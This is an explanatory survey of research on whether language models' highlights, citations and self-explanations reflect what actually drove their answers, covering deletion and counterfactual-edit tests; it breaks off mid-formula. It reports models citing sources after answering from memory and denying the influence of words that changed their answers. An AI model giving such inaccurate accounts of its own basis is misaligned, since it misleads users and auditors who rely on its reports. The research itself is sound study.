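# Can language models be trusted to highlight the parts of a document that drove their answer?

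## What a highlight claims about an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions from a document that a user has uploaded or a search engine has found. Many products also mark the parts of the document that the answer is supposedly based on. A highlight is any word, sentence, passage, quote or other part of the input that a system presents as the basis of its answer. Researchers also use the terms rationales, attributions and citations. Their main question is whether highlights mark the text that caused the answer or only text that would justify it.

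### Four ways to mark the evidence

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The document is a short encyclopedia paragraph which says that Harrison lived from 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and that his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The model answers that he was 25.

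The model can then list the words it relied on, perhaps "1943" and "1968". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls this kind of explanation token importance. The model can instead attach a numbered citation that leads to the paragraph, or copy out a quote, such as the clause about November 1968. These are all self-reported highlights, because the model writes them itself. A separate program produces computed highlights by taking measurements on the model and giving each word or sentence a score.

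The distinction between citation and quote is less clear in products. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on the Claude models, software first splits the document into sentences. The model writes references in a fixed format as it answers, and the software converts each one into the passage and its position in the file. The quote's wording therefore comes straight from the file, but the model chose the passage, so the highlight is still self-reported.

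### From document to answer

Computed highlights make little sense without some idea of what there is to measure. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The text the model starts from is the prompt, and the part of the prompt that holds the document is the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write C for the context, Q for the question and R for a response made of tokens r₁ to rₙ. The probability of the whole response is a product:

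p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the document, the question and what the model has already written. We can therefore say that a sentence influenced the answer if its presence in C changed these probabilities. Influence can be a matter of degree, since the model might still answer 25 without the sentence, but with lower probability.

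A language model uses a mechanism called attention to carry information from one position in the text to another. At each token, the model computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and mixes in their internal representations in proportion to those weights. Adding up the weights on each sentence gives one kind of computed highlight. The weights show where a step of the computation drew information from, but not how that information affected the answer. Another kind of highlight comes from deleting sentences and recording how far the probability of the response falls.

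Often the user supplies no document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages in a collection and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer, frequently with citations. Retrieval gives the model fresh or specialised material, but the model still has its prior knowledge, known in papers as parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without the document. This very likely includes *Wonderwall Music* and its maker's birthday. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a resulting problem with citations: a model can answer from memory and append a correct reference that played no part in producing the answer.

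### Support, plausibility and influence

Someone who sees the two dates highlighted beside the answer "25" may conclude that the dates support the answer, that they are a convincing reason for it, or that they led the model to it.

A text supports a claim if the claim follows from it. Rashkin and colleagues turn this into a test. A person first rewrites the claim so that it stands alone, so "he was 25" becomes a sentence naming Harrison and the album. They then put "According to" and the source in front of it and ask whether a reader would agree. Here a reader would, after doing a subtraction. Such cases are harder to judge than they look, since the reader must also work out that "his" album is Harrison's. Papers on RAG call this property citation correctness. It is a relation between two texts and doesn't involve the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative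 and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that the same sources would support the answer just as well if a different model had written it.

A highlight is plausible if it looks like a good reason to a human reader, whether or not it influenced the answer. Plausibility varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

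A highlight is faithful if it marks text that influenced the answer a particular model gave on a particular run. Worledge and colleagues call such attributions contributive, and distinguish them from corroborative attributions, which identify text that supports the answer. They had training data in mind, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply both terms to text in the prompt.

In the Harrison paragraph, a highlight can have some of these properties without the others. Highlighting the "25" in "25 February" would match the answer exactly and might satisfy someone in a hurry, but a day of the month is not evidence of anyone's age. The two years do support the answer, but a reader scanning for "25" may find them unconvincing until they do the arithmetic.

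A sentence can also influence an answer without supporting it. If the document also had a sentence about a later album, from May 1969, the model might confuse the two records and answer 26. The added sentence would have caused the error, so a faithful highlight would have to mark it. A search for supporting text would find nothing, because the document doesn't imply that Harrison was 26 when his first album appeared. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see a practical use for highlighting the misread sentence, since someone correcting the answer needs to find it.

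Most of the difficulty arises when the model could already produce the answer before reading the document. It writes 25 from prior knowledge and then cites the paragraph. The citation supports the answer and any reader would accept it, but the paragraph did not influence the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that says so. Readers cannot detect this by inspecting the citation, because the output is identical to that of a model that learned the fact from the document.

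The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Some work on RAG calls an answer faithful if its source supports it, whether or not the source influenced it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. By that stricter standard, the misread sentence about the later album could never be a faithful citation. Defining "faithful" as influence alone has the advantage that a highlight can count as faithful even when it marks text the model misread.

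### Necessary and sufficient text

Influence is invisible on the page, so researchers look for it by changing the input. Text is necessary if removing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if the answer survives when only that text is kept. (Some authors speak of altering instead of removing: *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes necessary features as those whose alteration changes the prediction.)

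For a model that has never come across George Harrison, the birth date and the release date are each necessary, and they are sufficient only together. If the document repeats the birth date further down, neither copy is necessary any more, because the model can use the other. The passage the model read has stopped being necessary because of a change elsewhere in the document.

A model's prior knowledge acts like another copy of the text that can't be removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a software manual stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model already knows this fact, removing the sentence leaves the answer unchanged, and a method based on removal may score the sentence near zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the sentence was irrelevant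 or that the model could have given the same answer without it.

A model may also use a sentence that it didn't need. A model that can recall Harrison's birthday, for example, may still have taken it from the page. If it gives the same answer after the page is deleted, that shows it can answer without the page, but not whether it used the page the first time. So if removing a sentence changes the answer, that is good evidence that the sentence influenced it, but an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the sentence had no influence.

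### Why convincing highlights are a poor guide

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account of the difference between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness in this sense covers more than influence, since a highlight marks only which text mattered, not how the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often conflated plausibility with faithfulness, and they considered this dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

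Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't grade faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misstated what the model had relied on.

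They also warn against requiring perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. This seems right for highlights, which often can't do better than mark most of what mattered.

The way language models are trained gives a particular reason to keep the two properties apart. Agarwal and colleagues observe that developers train these models on human writing and then reward responses that human raters find coherent. Both steps favour explanations that sound right to people, but neither involves checking an explanation against the computation behind the answer.

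### A highlight written after the answer

When the user asks for evidence after getting an answer, the model runs again on a prompt that now contains the document, the question, the answer "25" and the request to name the important words. It computes likely next tokens from this prompt, as it does from any other. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes producing the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The highlight is new text, not a readout of the earlier computation. If the user pasted in an answer written by a person and asked the model which words it had relied on to reach it, the model could produce a list in the same way.

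In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the highlight together doesn't remove the problem, because the explanation is still predicted text. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that requesting an explanation can also affect the decision, so the model may give a different answer than it would have without the request.

A model can also produce the highlight before the answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) considers both orders. A highlight that comes first can influence the answer because it is part of the text the model uses to generate that answer. But the rest of the document is still in the prompt and may influence the answer too, and the model may already have been likely to give a particular answer when it chose which words to highlight.

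A highlight can hide what drove an answer even when one component selects words and another decides from those words alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, gives an invented example. A film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" at its length. The selecting component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, decides on that basis, and passes on only "disappointed". The highlight shows everything the deciding component received but omits "Iran", the word that determined the answer. The marked words look the same whether the highlight is a summary, made before any decision and containing everything that informed it, or evidence picked afterwards to support a decision already made.

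None of this proves that self-reported highlights are wrong. Sarkar argues that an explanation cannot reflect the prediction process if the model has no access to information about that process, but attention gives it some. While writing the highlight, the model draws on internal representations at earlier tokens, including those of the document and the answer, and these may carry traces of how it reached the answer. Highlights could also be accurate for a simpler reason. The same weights process the same document both times, so a model that works out ages from birth years may well pick out the birth year when asked what was important. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations contain information about their criteria. We need to measure how often highlights are accurate, because we can't infer it from how the model produces them.

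### Which uses need which claim

Someone who only wants to know Harrison's age needs passages that support the answer. The reader can subtract one date on the page from the other, and it doesn't matter whether the model did the same. Worledge and colleagues put question answering and fact checking among the uses that need support. In its documentation, Anthropic promises passages that "support each claim", which is the right promise for this purpose, and makes no promise that those passages influenced the answer. In teaching, plausibility may even matter most. Agarwal and colleagues remark that a student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than by a true account of how the model arrived at 120.

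Wallat and colleagues argue that readers cannot always rely on checking. Legal and medical documents can be so complex that a reader struggles to verify the claim against the source and instead assumes that the model worked from it. An unfaithful citation then does harm even though it is correct. This objection is strong where checking is difficult, but much weaker where the evidence is two dates in a paragraph.

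Auditing a decision or checking it for bias requires knowing what influenced it. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels as its reasons, but actually relied on the weekday of the appointment. The physician finds the stated reasons medically sensible and accepts the prediction. A passage that merely supports the prediction doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know what the model relied on. According to Worledge and colleagues, debugging requires both influence and support, because an engineer wants to know which text produced a bad output and whether that text bears on what the output states.

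Some laws require disclosure of what actually influenced a decision. A US lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons, and the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A sensible reason that the lender did not actually consider would not meet this rule. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Similarly, a faithful highlight accurately shows which material influenced an answer without explaining the reasoning.

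## Deleting the highlighted words

One way to test whether a highlighted sentence drove a model's answer is to delete the sentence and run the model again. Researchers call this a deletion, erasure or ablation test. It is easy to run, but both a pass and a failure can be misleading.

### From three runs to two scores

The experimenter first gives the model the full document and the question, and records the answer and its probability. Then the experimenter removes the highlighted words, gives the model the remaining text with the same question, and records the probability of the original answer, even if the model now gives a different one. A third run uses only the highlighted words. Each run needs a new session, because a model that can still see the earlier conversation may repeat its previous answer.

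Two formulas turn the probabilities into scores. Both come from ERASER, a benchmark for highlights that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | highlight alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that deleting the highlighted words made the answer much less probable, so those words were necessary or nearly so. A high sufficiency score, despite the name, means that the highlighted words alone are not enough to produce the answer, while a score near zero means that they are.

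A highlight that covers the entire document scores very well on both measures, since deleting the highlighted words leaves no text and keeping only those words leaves the document unchanged. Models sometimes highlight this way. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) first asked models to mark the important words in sentences from film reviews. The models marked 80% of the words, while human annotators had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then limited how many words a model could mark in each sentence, based on the number people had marked. As a baseline, they also deleted the same number of random words, since losing a third of a sentence could change the answer regardless of which words were deleted.

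### When a document states the answer twice

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice the landlord must give. The lease says two months in a summary on the first page and says so again in clause 12. The model answers "two months" and highlights the sentence in the summary. The figures here are invented:

| What the model reads | Probability of "two months" |
|---|---|
| The whole lease | 0.95 |
| The lease without the summary sentence | 0.93 |
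| The lease without either sentence | 0.20 |
| The summary sentence alone | 0.92 |

The highlight's comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, about what an irrelevant sentence would score. Its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03, nearly perfect. If the model had highlighted both sentences, comprehensiveness would have been 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The remaining 0.20 reflects what the model can guess from the rest of the lease and its prior knowledge of leases.

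Suppose deleting only clause 12 also lowers the probability by 0.02. Someone who deletes one sentence at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though deleting both lowers the probability by 0.75. Deleting sentences in groups would reveal this, but the number of possible groups doubles with each additional sentence in the document. Methods that compute highlights by deleting whole sentences have the same problem.

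The table also doesn't show which sentence the model used, since the four probabilities could be the same whether it used the summary, clause 12 or both. Many documents contain this kind of repetition. For example, a very negative film review usually states its verdict more than once.

### Early tests of self-reported highlights

The first tests of highlights that chatbots wrote themselves used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In one such test, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and give every word an importance score between −1 and 1. They could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they had it state its confidence as a number and used that instead. They compared its highlights with those computed by occlusion,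 which deletes one word at a time and records the change in confidence, and by LIME, which deletes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the results.

When ChatGPT gave its label first and the word scores afterwards, its highlights scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness and 0.22 on sufficiency. LIME scored 0.27 and 0.20, and occlusion 0.20 and 0.23. Asking the model for highlights thus worked about as well as measuring how it responded to altered inputs, and took far less computation, since LIME needed 183 altered inputs for an average sentence. But the methods differed greatly in which words they rated important. If quite different sets of words get nearly the same score, the test may not distinguish good highlights from bad ones.

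Huang and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and their data give a reason for it. ChatGPT's stated confidence changed little after small deletions. Removing a single word left it exactly the same for 54.5% of words when the label came first, and for 82.6% when the word scores came first. One review called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure movies ever. ChatGPT's confidence that the review was positive began at 0.90 and fell only to 0.80 when the researchers removed "greatest". It stayed at 0.80 as they removed the other descriptive words, then dropped to 0.50 when they removed "One".

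Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested highlights without using confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words needed to determine the answer, replaced those words with the marker REDACTED, and gave the result to the same model in a new session, where it could answer "unknown". If the model could no longer classify the text, they counted the highlight as faithful. In other tests, models themselves redacted the important words or rewrote the text so that the answer would change (a counterfactual edit). *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) later used one-word versions of such tasks in training.

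Madsen and colleagues tested five models on four tasks: judging film reviews, answering multiple-choice questions about two sets of stories, and deciding whether one text follows from another. No model was reliable throughout. The largest, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), listed words that did drive its answers when it judged whether one text followed from another and when it read very simple artificial stories, but not on the other two tasks. Mistral, a tenth of its size, was the best at listing the words that mattered in film reviews. Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, was generally the best at blacking out words in reviews and in the more natural stories, but its counterfactual edits never worked well.

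A model could also pass the counterfactual test without showing which words drove its answer. Llama 2 had to make a scathing review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. It rewrote nearly the whole review, calling the story thrilling and captivating, and in the new session it labelled the result positive. Madsen and colleagues counted the edit as faithful because the answer changed as requested. But Llama 2 had changed so much of the text that the edit doesn't show which words had made the original negative.

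### Human highlights pass the test too

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, ran the deletion test on highlights made by people as well as on the models' own. They had three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters sort 200 titles of food recalls by hazard, such as allergens or biological contamination, and judge 200 snippets of film reviews. After each answer, they asked the model for the phrases that had influenced the answer most, requesting as many as human annotators had marked. They then masked the text a fifth at a time, in one series starting with the most important words and in the other with the least important. If the highlights are good, the answer should change early in the first series and as late as possible in the second.

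On the food recalls, the self-reported and human highlights were both among the most faithful that Randl and colleagues tested. On the film reviews, the human highlights were more faithful than the self-reported ones for the two larger models. The annotators had marked evidence for the correct label, not for anything a model had done. Randl and colleagues concluded that self-reported highlights pass the deletion test because they mimic human assessment. In a follow-up, *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. They describe a self-reported highlight as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

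Brandl and Eberle found much the same with four other models. They used film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and news articles that annotators had searched for signs of forced labour. They measured agreement between highlights with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the English reviews, three models agreed with people at 0.53 to 0.60 and the fourth at 0.32 to 0.35. On forced labour, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. They also computed highlights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer's score back through the network to the input. These had almost nothing in common with the human or self-reported highlights. Yet masking the human, self-reported or computed highlights reduced the probability of the answer by similar amounts. The computed method often gave the most weight to the task instructions, such as the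 definition of a forced-labour indicator, which may be why masking the words it highlighted in the article had only a limited effect.

Self-reported highlights can still be faithful. If a review calls a film "dreadful", a person and a model may both rely on that word, and highlighting it is correct whoever does it. But passing the deletion test doesn't show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside model with the same evidence lacks. A good guess about what would sway a reader will also pass if the model is swayed by the same things. Such a guess would fail for the imaginary epilepsy model from the previous section, which relied on the weekday of the appointment, because no physician would think to highlight the weekday.

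The early experiments contained few such cases. Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that a model had misclassified, and Brandl and Eberle requested highlights only after correct answers. They had practical reasons. For instance, if a model has already called a positive review negative, a request to make the review negative can succeed without any edit. But a model's reasons are most likely to differ from a person's when its answer is wrong, which is also when an explanation would often be most useful.

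One result from Madsen and colleagues fits the idea of mimicry. Some of their prompts asked how "you" would classify a text, and others asked how "a human" would. They thought the "you" wording might matter if a model could represent its own behaviour. It made little difference for Llama 2, as one would expect if the model answered both questions from the same general knowledge of how people read. This is only a hint, since a model might ignore the wording for other reasons.

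### Influential words that models dismiss

A highlight can also leave out words that mattered. Deleting the highlighted words won't reveal the omission if they include enough real evidence that removing them changes the answer. To look for such omissions, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, first measured which words had influenced a model and then asked the model about those words.

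The researchers tested two Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion. The questions came from a set of arithmetic problems, a broad knowledge exam and a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. For each word of this reasoning, the researchers deleted one earlier word, kept the rest, and recomputed the probabilities for the next token. They called the deleted word a pivot word if the most probable token changed and either the old or the new top token was the one the model had written. They then showed the model the problem and its reasoning with the pivot word marked, and asked whether deleting that word would change the next word.

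The right answer was always yes. The Qwen models answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, depending on the model and the set of questions, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. Larger models were not consistently better. Because these rates cover only words that did matter, a model that always answered yes would make no errors. Some of the gap between Qwen and Gemma may therefore reflect how readily each model answers yes.

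Jiang and colleagues also measured the influence of each word of the prompt on the response as a whole. They took L, the average log-probability per token of the response the model had written, and compared its value with and without word k:

Δₖ = | L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt) |

Jiang and colleagues kept words with Δₖ of at least 0.1, which corresponds to a change of roughly 10% in the probability of a typical token. When they asked the models whether the response depended on these words, the models said no for 9.1% to 68.0% of them. This range is harder to interpret because the instructions said that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the model towards dismissing such words, and they did not test a neutral wording.

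Most denials were about weaker influences. For the smaller Qwen model on the misconception questions, the denial rate was 68.0% among 269 words at the 0.1 threshold, but 40.0% among the 55 words above 0.3. For the larger Gemma model, it fell from 19.8% to 1.4%. On arithmetic, the larger Qwen model's rate instead rose from 38.5% to 44.2% as the threshold increased to 0.5.

People tend to dismiss the same words as the models do. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 pivot words that the smaller Qwen model had dismissed, with only one rater per word, and judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also asked people and two outside models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the yes-or-no question about a sample of pivot words. The tested models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.57 to 0.65 and with the outside models at 0.55 to 0.66. Jiang and colleagues take this as support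 for using a model as its own judge. The agreement also suggests that the models were judging which words looked relevant, as any reader might, without detecting which words had affected them. The two outside models agreed with each other more closely, at 0.68 to 0.72, than either did with the model under test.

### Does it matter which word came next?

In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the smaller Qwen model had written that something was "completely safe and harmless", followed by "While they are not a". The most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4%. The model had judged the "and" 17 words earlier irrelevant, but deleting it reduced the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" as the most probable word, at 12.1%.

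In one sense the model was wrong, since the deletion did change the next word. But the two words had similar probabilities from the start, so a slight disturbance was enough to swap them. If they are near-synonyms in context, someone who asks why the model called the thing safe wants to see the text that determined that claim, not a conjunction that changed the wording. A highlight that marked every word with some effect on the phrasing would cover most of the page. Before running a deletion test, researchers therefore need to decide whether "the answer" means the exact wording, the claim or the final choice, because a word can influence one without affecting the others.

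Some of the dismissed words did affect the final answer. For each arithmetic problem, Jiang and colleagues took the most influential prompt word that the smaller Qwen model had dismissed, set the model's stored representations of that word to zero, and had the model answer again. In 54.7% of cases, the first difference between the two responses was an ordinary word rather than a number, logical term or name. But 29.4% of the responses changed in substance, and 23.0% ended in a different final answer, so a user who relied on the model's denial in those cases would have been misled about the result. Wrong answers became right in 13.5% of cases, and right answers became wrong in 4.6%. The typical dismissed word probably matters less, because the test used only the most influential ones.

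Suppressing one word per problem that the model had dismissed raised its arithmetic accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2%. Suppressing the most influential word, whether or not the model had dismissed it, cut accuracy to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. The model's judgements therefore give some indication of which words a correct solution requires. But here, too, other models judged the words at least as well as the model itself, with accuracy reaching 82.7% using GPT-5.6's judgements and 83.0% using Gemini's.

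### Unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter the input are unreliable for language models, partly because the altered text may be unlike anything a person would write. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) explains that a model may behave differently because the shortened sentence is odd, not because important information is missing.

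In a 2024 experiment, Randl and colleagues masked food-recall titles completely, and the smallest model always answered "biological". About 30% of the titles had already received that label, so masking those titles completely could not change the answer, however good the highlight was. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model labelled 92% of the masked titles "foreign bodies", while Llama 3 answered in 83% of cases that the text was missing. The score therefore depends partly on how a model responds to fully masked text. The researchers also had to use different masking symbols for the two model families, which may account for some of the difference.

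*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways of removing important words and found that the ranking of highlighting methods changed significantly depending on which was used. For an off-the-shelf Gemma model, masked or shortened texts were often out of distribution, meaning unlike normal text. Models with extra training on the task handled such texts better. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) adds that masking one word after another can resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for small changes that make a model fail. A large drop in probability may then show that the model is fragile, which undermines comparisons between models.

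Researchers have tried several remedies. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages the results of cutting words out, replacing them with a mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to them, so that the result doesn't depend on the oddities of any one method. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses models built to handle masked text, which addresses the problem more directly but only for those models. *Counterfactuals As a Means* uses an editing program to replace the words with natural alternatives and reports consistent rankings, but the replacements add new information.

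Madsen and colleagues replaced each word with a visible marker and told the model what the marker meant. They found similar results when the model did the redacting itself, and argue that the markers cannot be distorting the results because text a model produces is normal for that model. This argument is only partly convincing. A model can write a text full of gaps on request and still be bad at reading one, in which case both versions of the test would be distorted in the same way.

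Keeping only the highlighted words usually changes a document more than deleting them, because most of the text disappears. A model may then make assumptions about what the missing text contained. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) addresses this problem by evaluating whether explanations are sufficient under the model's own beliefs about its inputs.

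### Unstable answers

The same model can give different answers and explanations when the same prompt is run again. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that a single run should not count as definitive evidence. Even a small change to the prompt, such as removing a comma, may unexpectedly change the answer. An answer may therefore change after a deletion even if the deleted words had little to do with it.

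Huang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues removed most of the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable token, and Brandl and Eberle repeated their experiments with three random seeds. Comparing probabilities also helps, since they can be read directly and don't depend on which answer the system happens to draw. Because even a comma can change the answer, experiments also need a control in which equally many other words are deleted. If deleting the highlighted words changes the answer much more often, chance sensitivity cannot explain the difference. This comparison works well across hundreds of texts, but the evidence is still weak for a single highlight on a single answer, which is what a user has.

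Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a model may ignore the text and answer from memory, or keep reporting a sentiment after every emotional word is gone. They accept that this can count against a highlight, because the marked words were not necessary if the model answers just as confidently without them. But a second copy of the information, in the document or in the model's memory, would give the same result. Running the model without the document helps to tell these two sources apart. If the model still answers "two months" without the lease, memory or guesswork is enough to produce the answer. If it doesn't, the evidence was somewhere in the document, and the experimenter can look for the other copy.

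### When the request changes the answer

Huang and colleagues measured how much asking for highlights can affect the answers. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the film reviews correctly when it only had to give a label. When it also had to explain the label, accuracy dropped to between 80% and 88%, depending on the kind of explanation and whether it came before or after the label. Accuracy fell even when the label came first, because the instructions to explain were already in the prompt.

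Asking for the highlight in a later message, as Randl and colleagues did, avoids this because the answer already exists. Madsen and colleagues used separate sessions for the answer, the explanation and the check. This keeps the request for a highlight from affecting the answer, but it also weakens the connection between the two. In their standard prompt, they ask the model which words determine the sentiment of a paragraph, without mentioning its earlier classification. The model can respond well by marking the words that support the correct label, as a human annotator does.

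Many products write the answer and its citations together, so the two can't be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore treated each prompt as defining a different model, and used the same instructions for the original and the shortened text, including the request for an explanation. The scores then describe the answer the user received, even if the model would have answered differently without that request.

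## Editing the input so that the answer should change

An experimenter can rewrite a highlighted passage to support a different answer instead of deleting it. These counterfactual edits leave no gaps or mask symbols, so the result is much closer to something a person might write. The experimenter can also predict the new answer, whereas with deletion they can predict only that the old answer will become less likely. Researchers also use counterfactual edits to train models and to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers.

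### One edit to a lease

Suppose a lease gives the landlord's notice period only in clause 12, which requires two months. The model answers "two months" and highlights the clause. The experimenter changes "two" to "three", leaves the rest of the lease alone, and asks again in a new session.

If the model now answers "three months", the clause influences the answer as the highlight implies. This is better evidence than a drop in probability after a deletion, because a model that was merely disrupted by an unusual input would be unlikely to answer exactly three months. If the model still answers "two months", something else was enough to produce that answer, perhaps its prior knowledge of leases, and the highlight has failed the test. If the model answers "one month" or calls the period unclear, the edit had an effect but not the predicted one, so the highlight gets only partial support.

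Editing can also show which copy of repeated information a model follows, which deletion cannot. In the lease from the previous section, both the summary and clause 12 said two months. If the experimenter changes only clause 12, the answer should change if the model follows that clause and stay at two months if it follows the summary. However, the edit also makes the lease contradict itself, and a model might rely on the summary when the two agree but on the detailed clause when they don't.

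A changed answer shows that the model is sensitive to the edit, but not that the original words were the main cause of the original answer. Almost any passage can become decisive if the edit adds enough to it. Changing "the tenant, Ms Carter" to "the tenant, Ms Carter, whom the landlord may evict without notice" would probably change the answer, although her name had nothing to do with the original one. Replacing a detail with another of the same kind, such as one number with another, is safer.

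Even a like-for-like edit can change several facts at once. If an experimenter changes a patient's age in a medical record from 70 to 30, leaving the word "retired" in the next sentence makes the record less natural. But if the experimenter changes that word too, they no longer know which change affected the answer.

### When the model writes the edit

A model can also write the edit, as in the tests by Madsen and colleagues. The experimenter names a target answer and asks the model to revise the text so that it leads to that answer. Papers call the edit valid if the model gives the target answer when it reads the revised text in a new session. The words the model changed serve as a highlight, because they show what it treats as decisive.

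Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. The share of valid edits varied widely across models and tasks. On invented decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, 90% of the edits by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model were valid, compared with 33% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. When the models judged from a description whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the rate was 67% for the larger Llama, 53% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 100% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On school mathematics problems, most models had rates below 10%.

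The mathematics result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems, because a model could identify exactly which numbers it relies on and still fail the test through bad arithmetic. In one problem, a man fills a box with sweets in several steps, and Llama correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but Llama answered 26, so it made one arithmetic mistake in writing the problem and another in solving it.

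The edit also has to be checked in a new session, because a check in the same conversation doesn't isolate the edit's effect. When the models could still see their original answer and the request for an edit, validity on the income task rose to 99% for both the larger Llama and the larger Mistral. The conversation named the target answer, so a model could give it even if the edit alone would not have changed its answer. On the loan-type decisions, the same setup lowered the larger Llama's validity from 90% to 77%.

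### Large edits work and small ones fail

A valid edit is of little use if it rewrites nearly everything, as Llama 2's edit of the Ned Kelly review did. But nobody can search all possible rewrites of ordinary prose for the smallest one that works. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. One task gave a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked whether the price was above $1.5 million. There were 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers could ask the model about every one and find the house closest to the original that changed the answer. The other tasks were to predict income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts about a patient.

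To measure the size of an edit, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results over the p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The excess distance is how much further the model went than it needed to:

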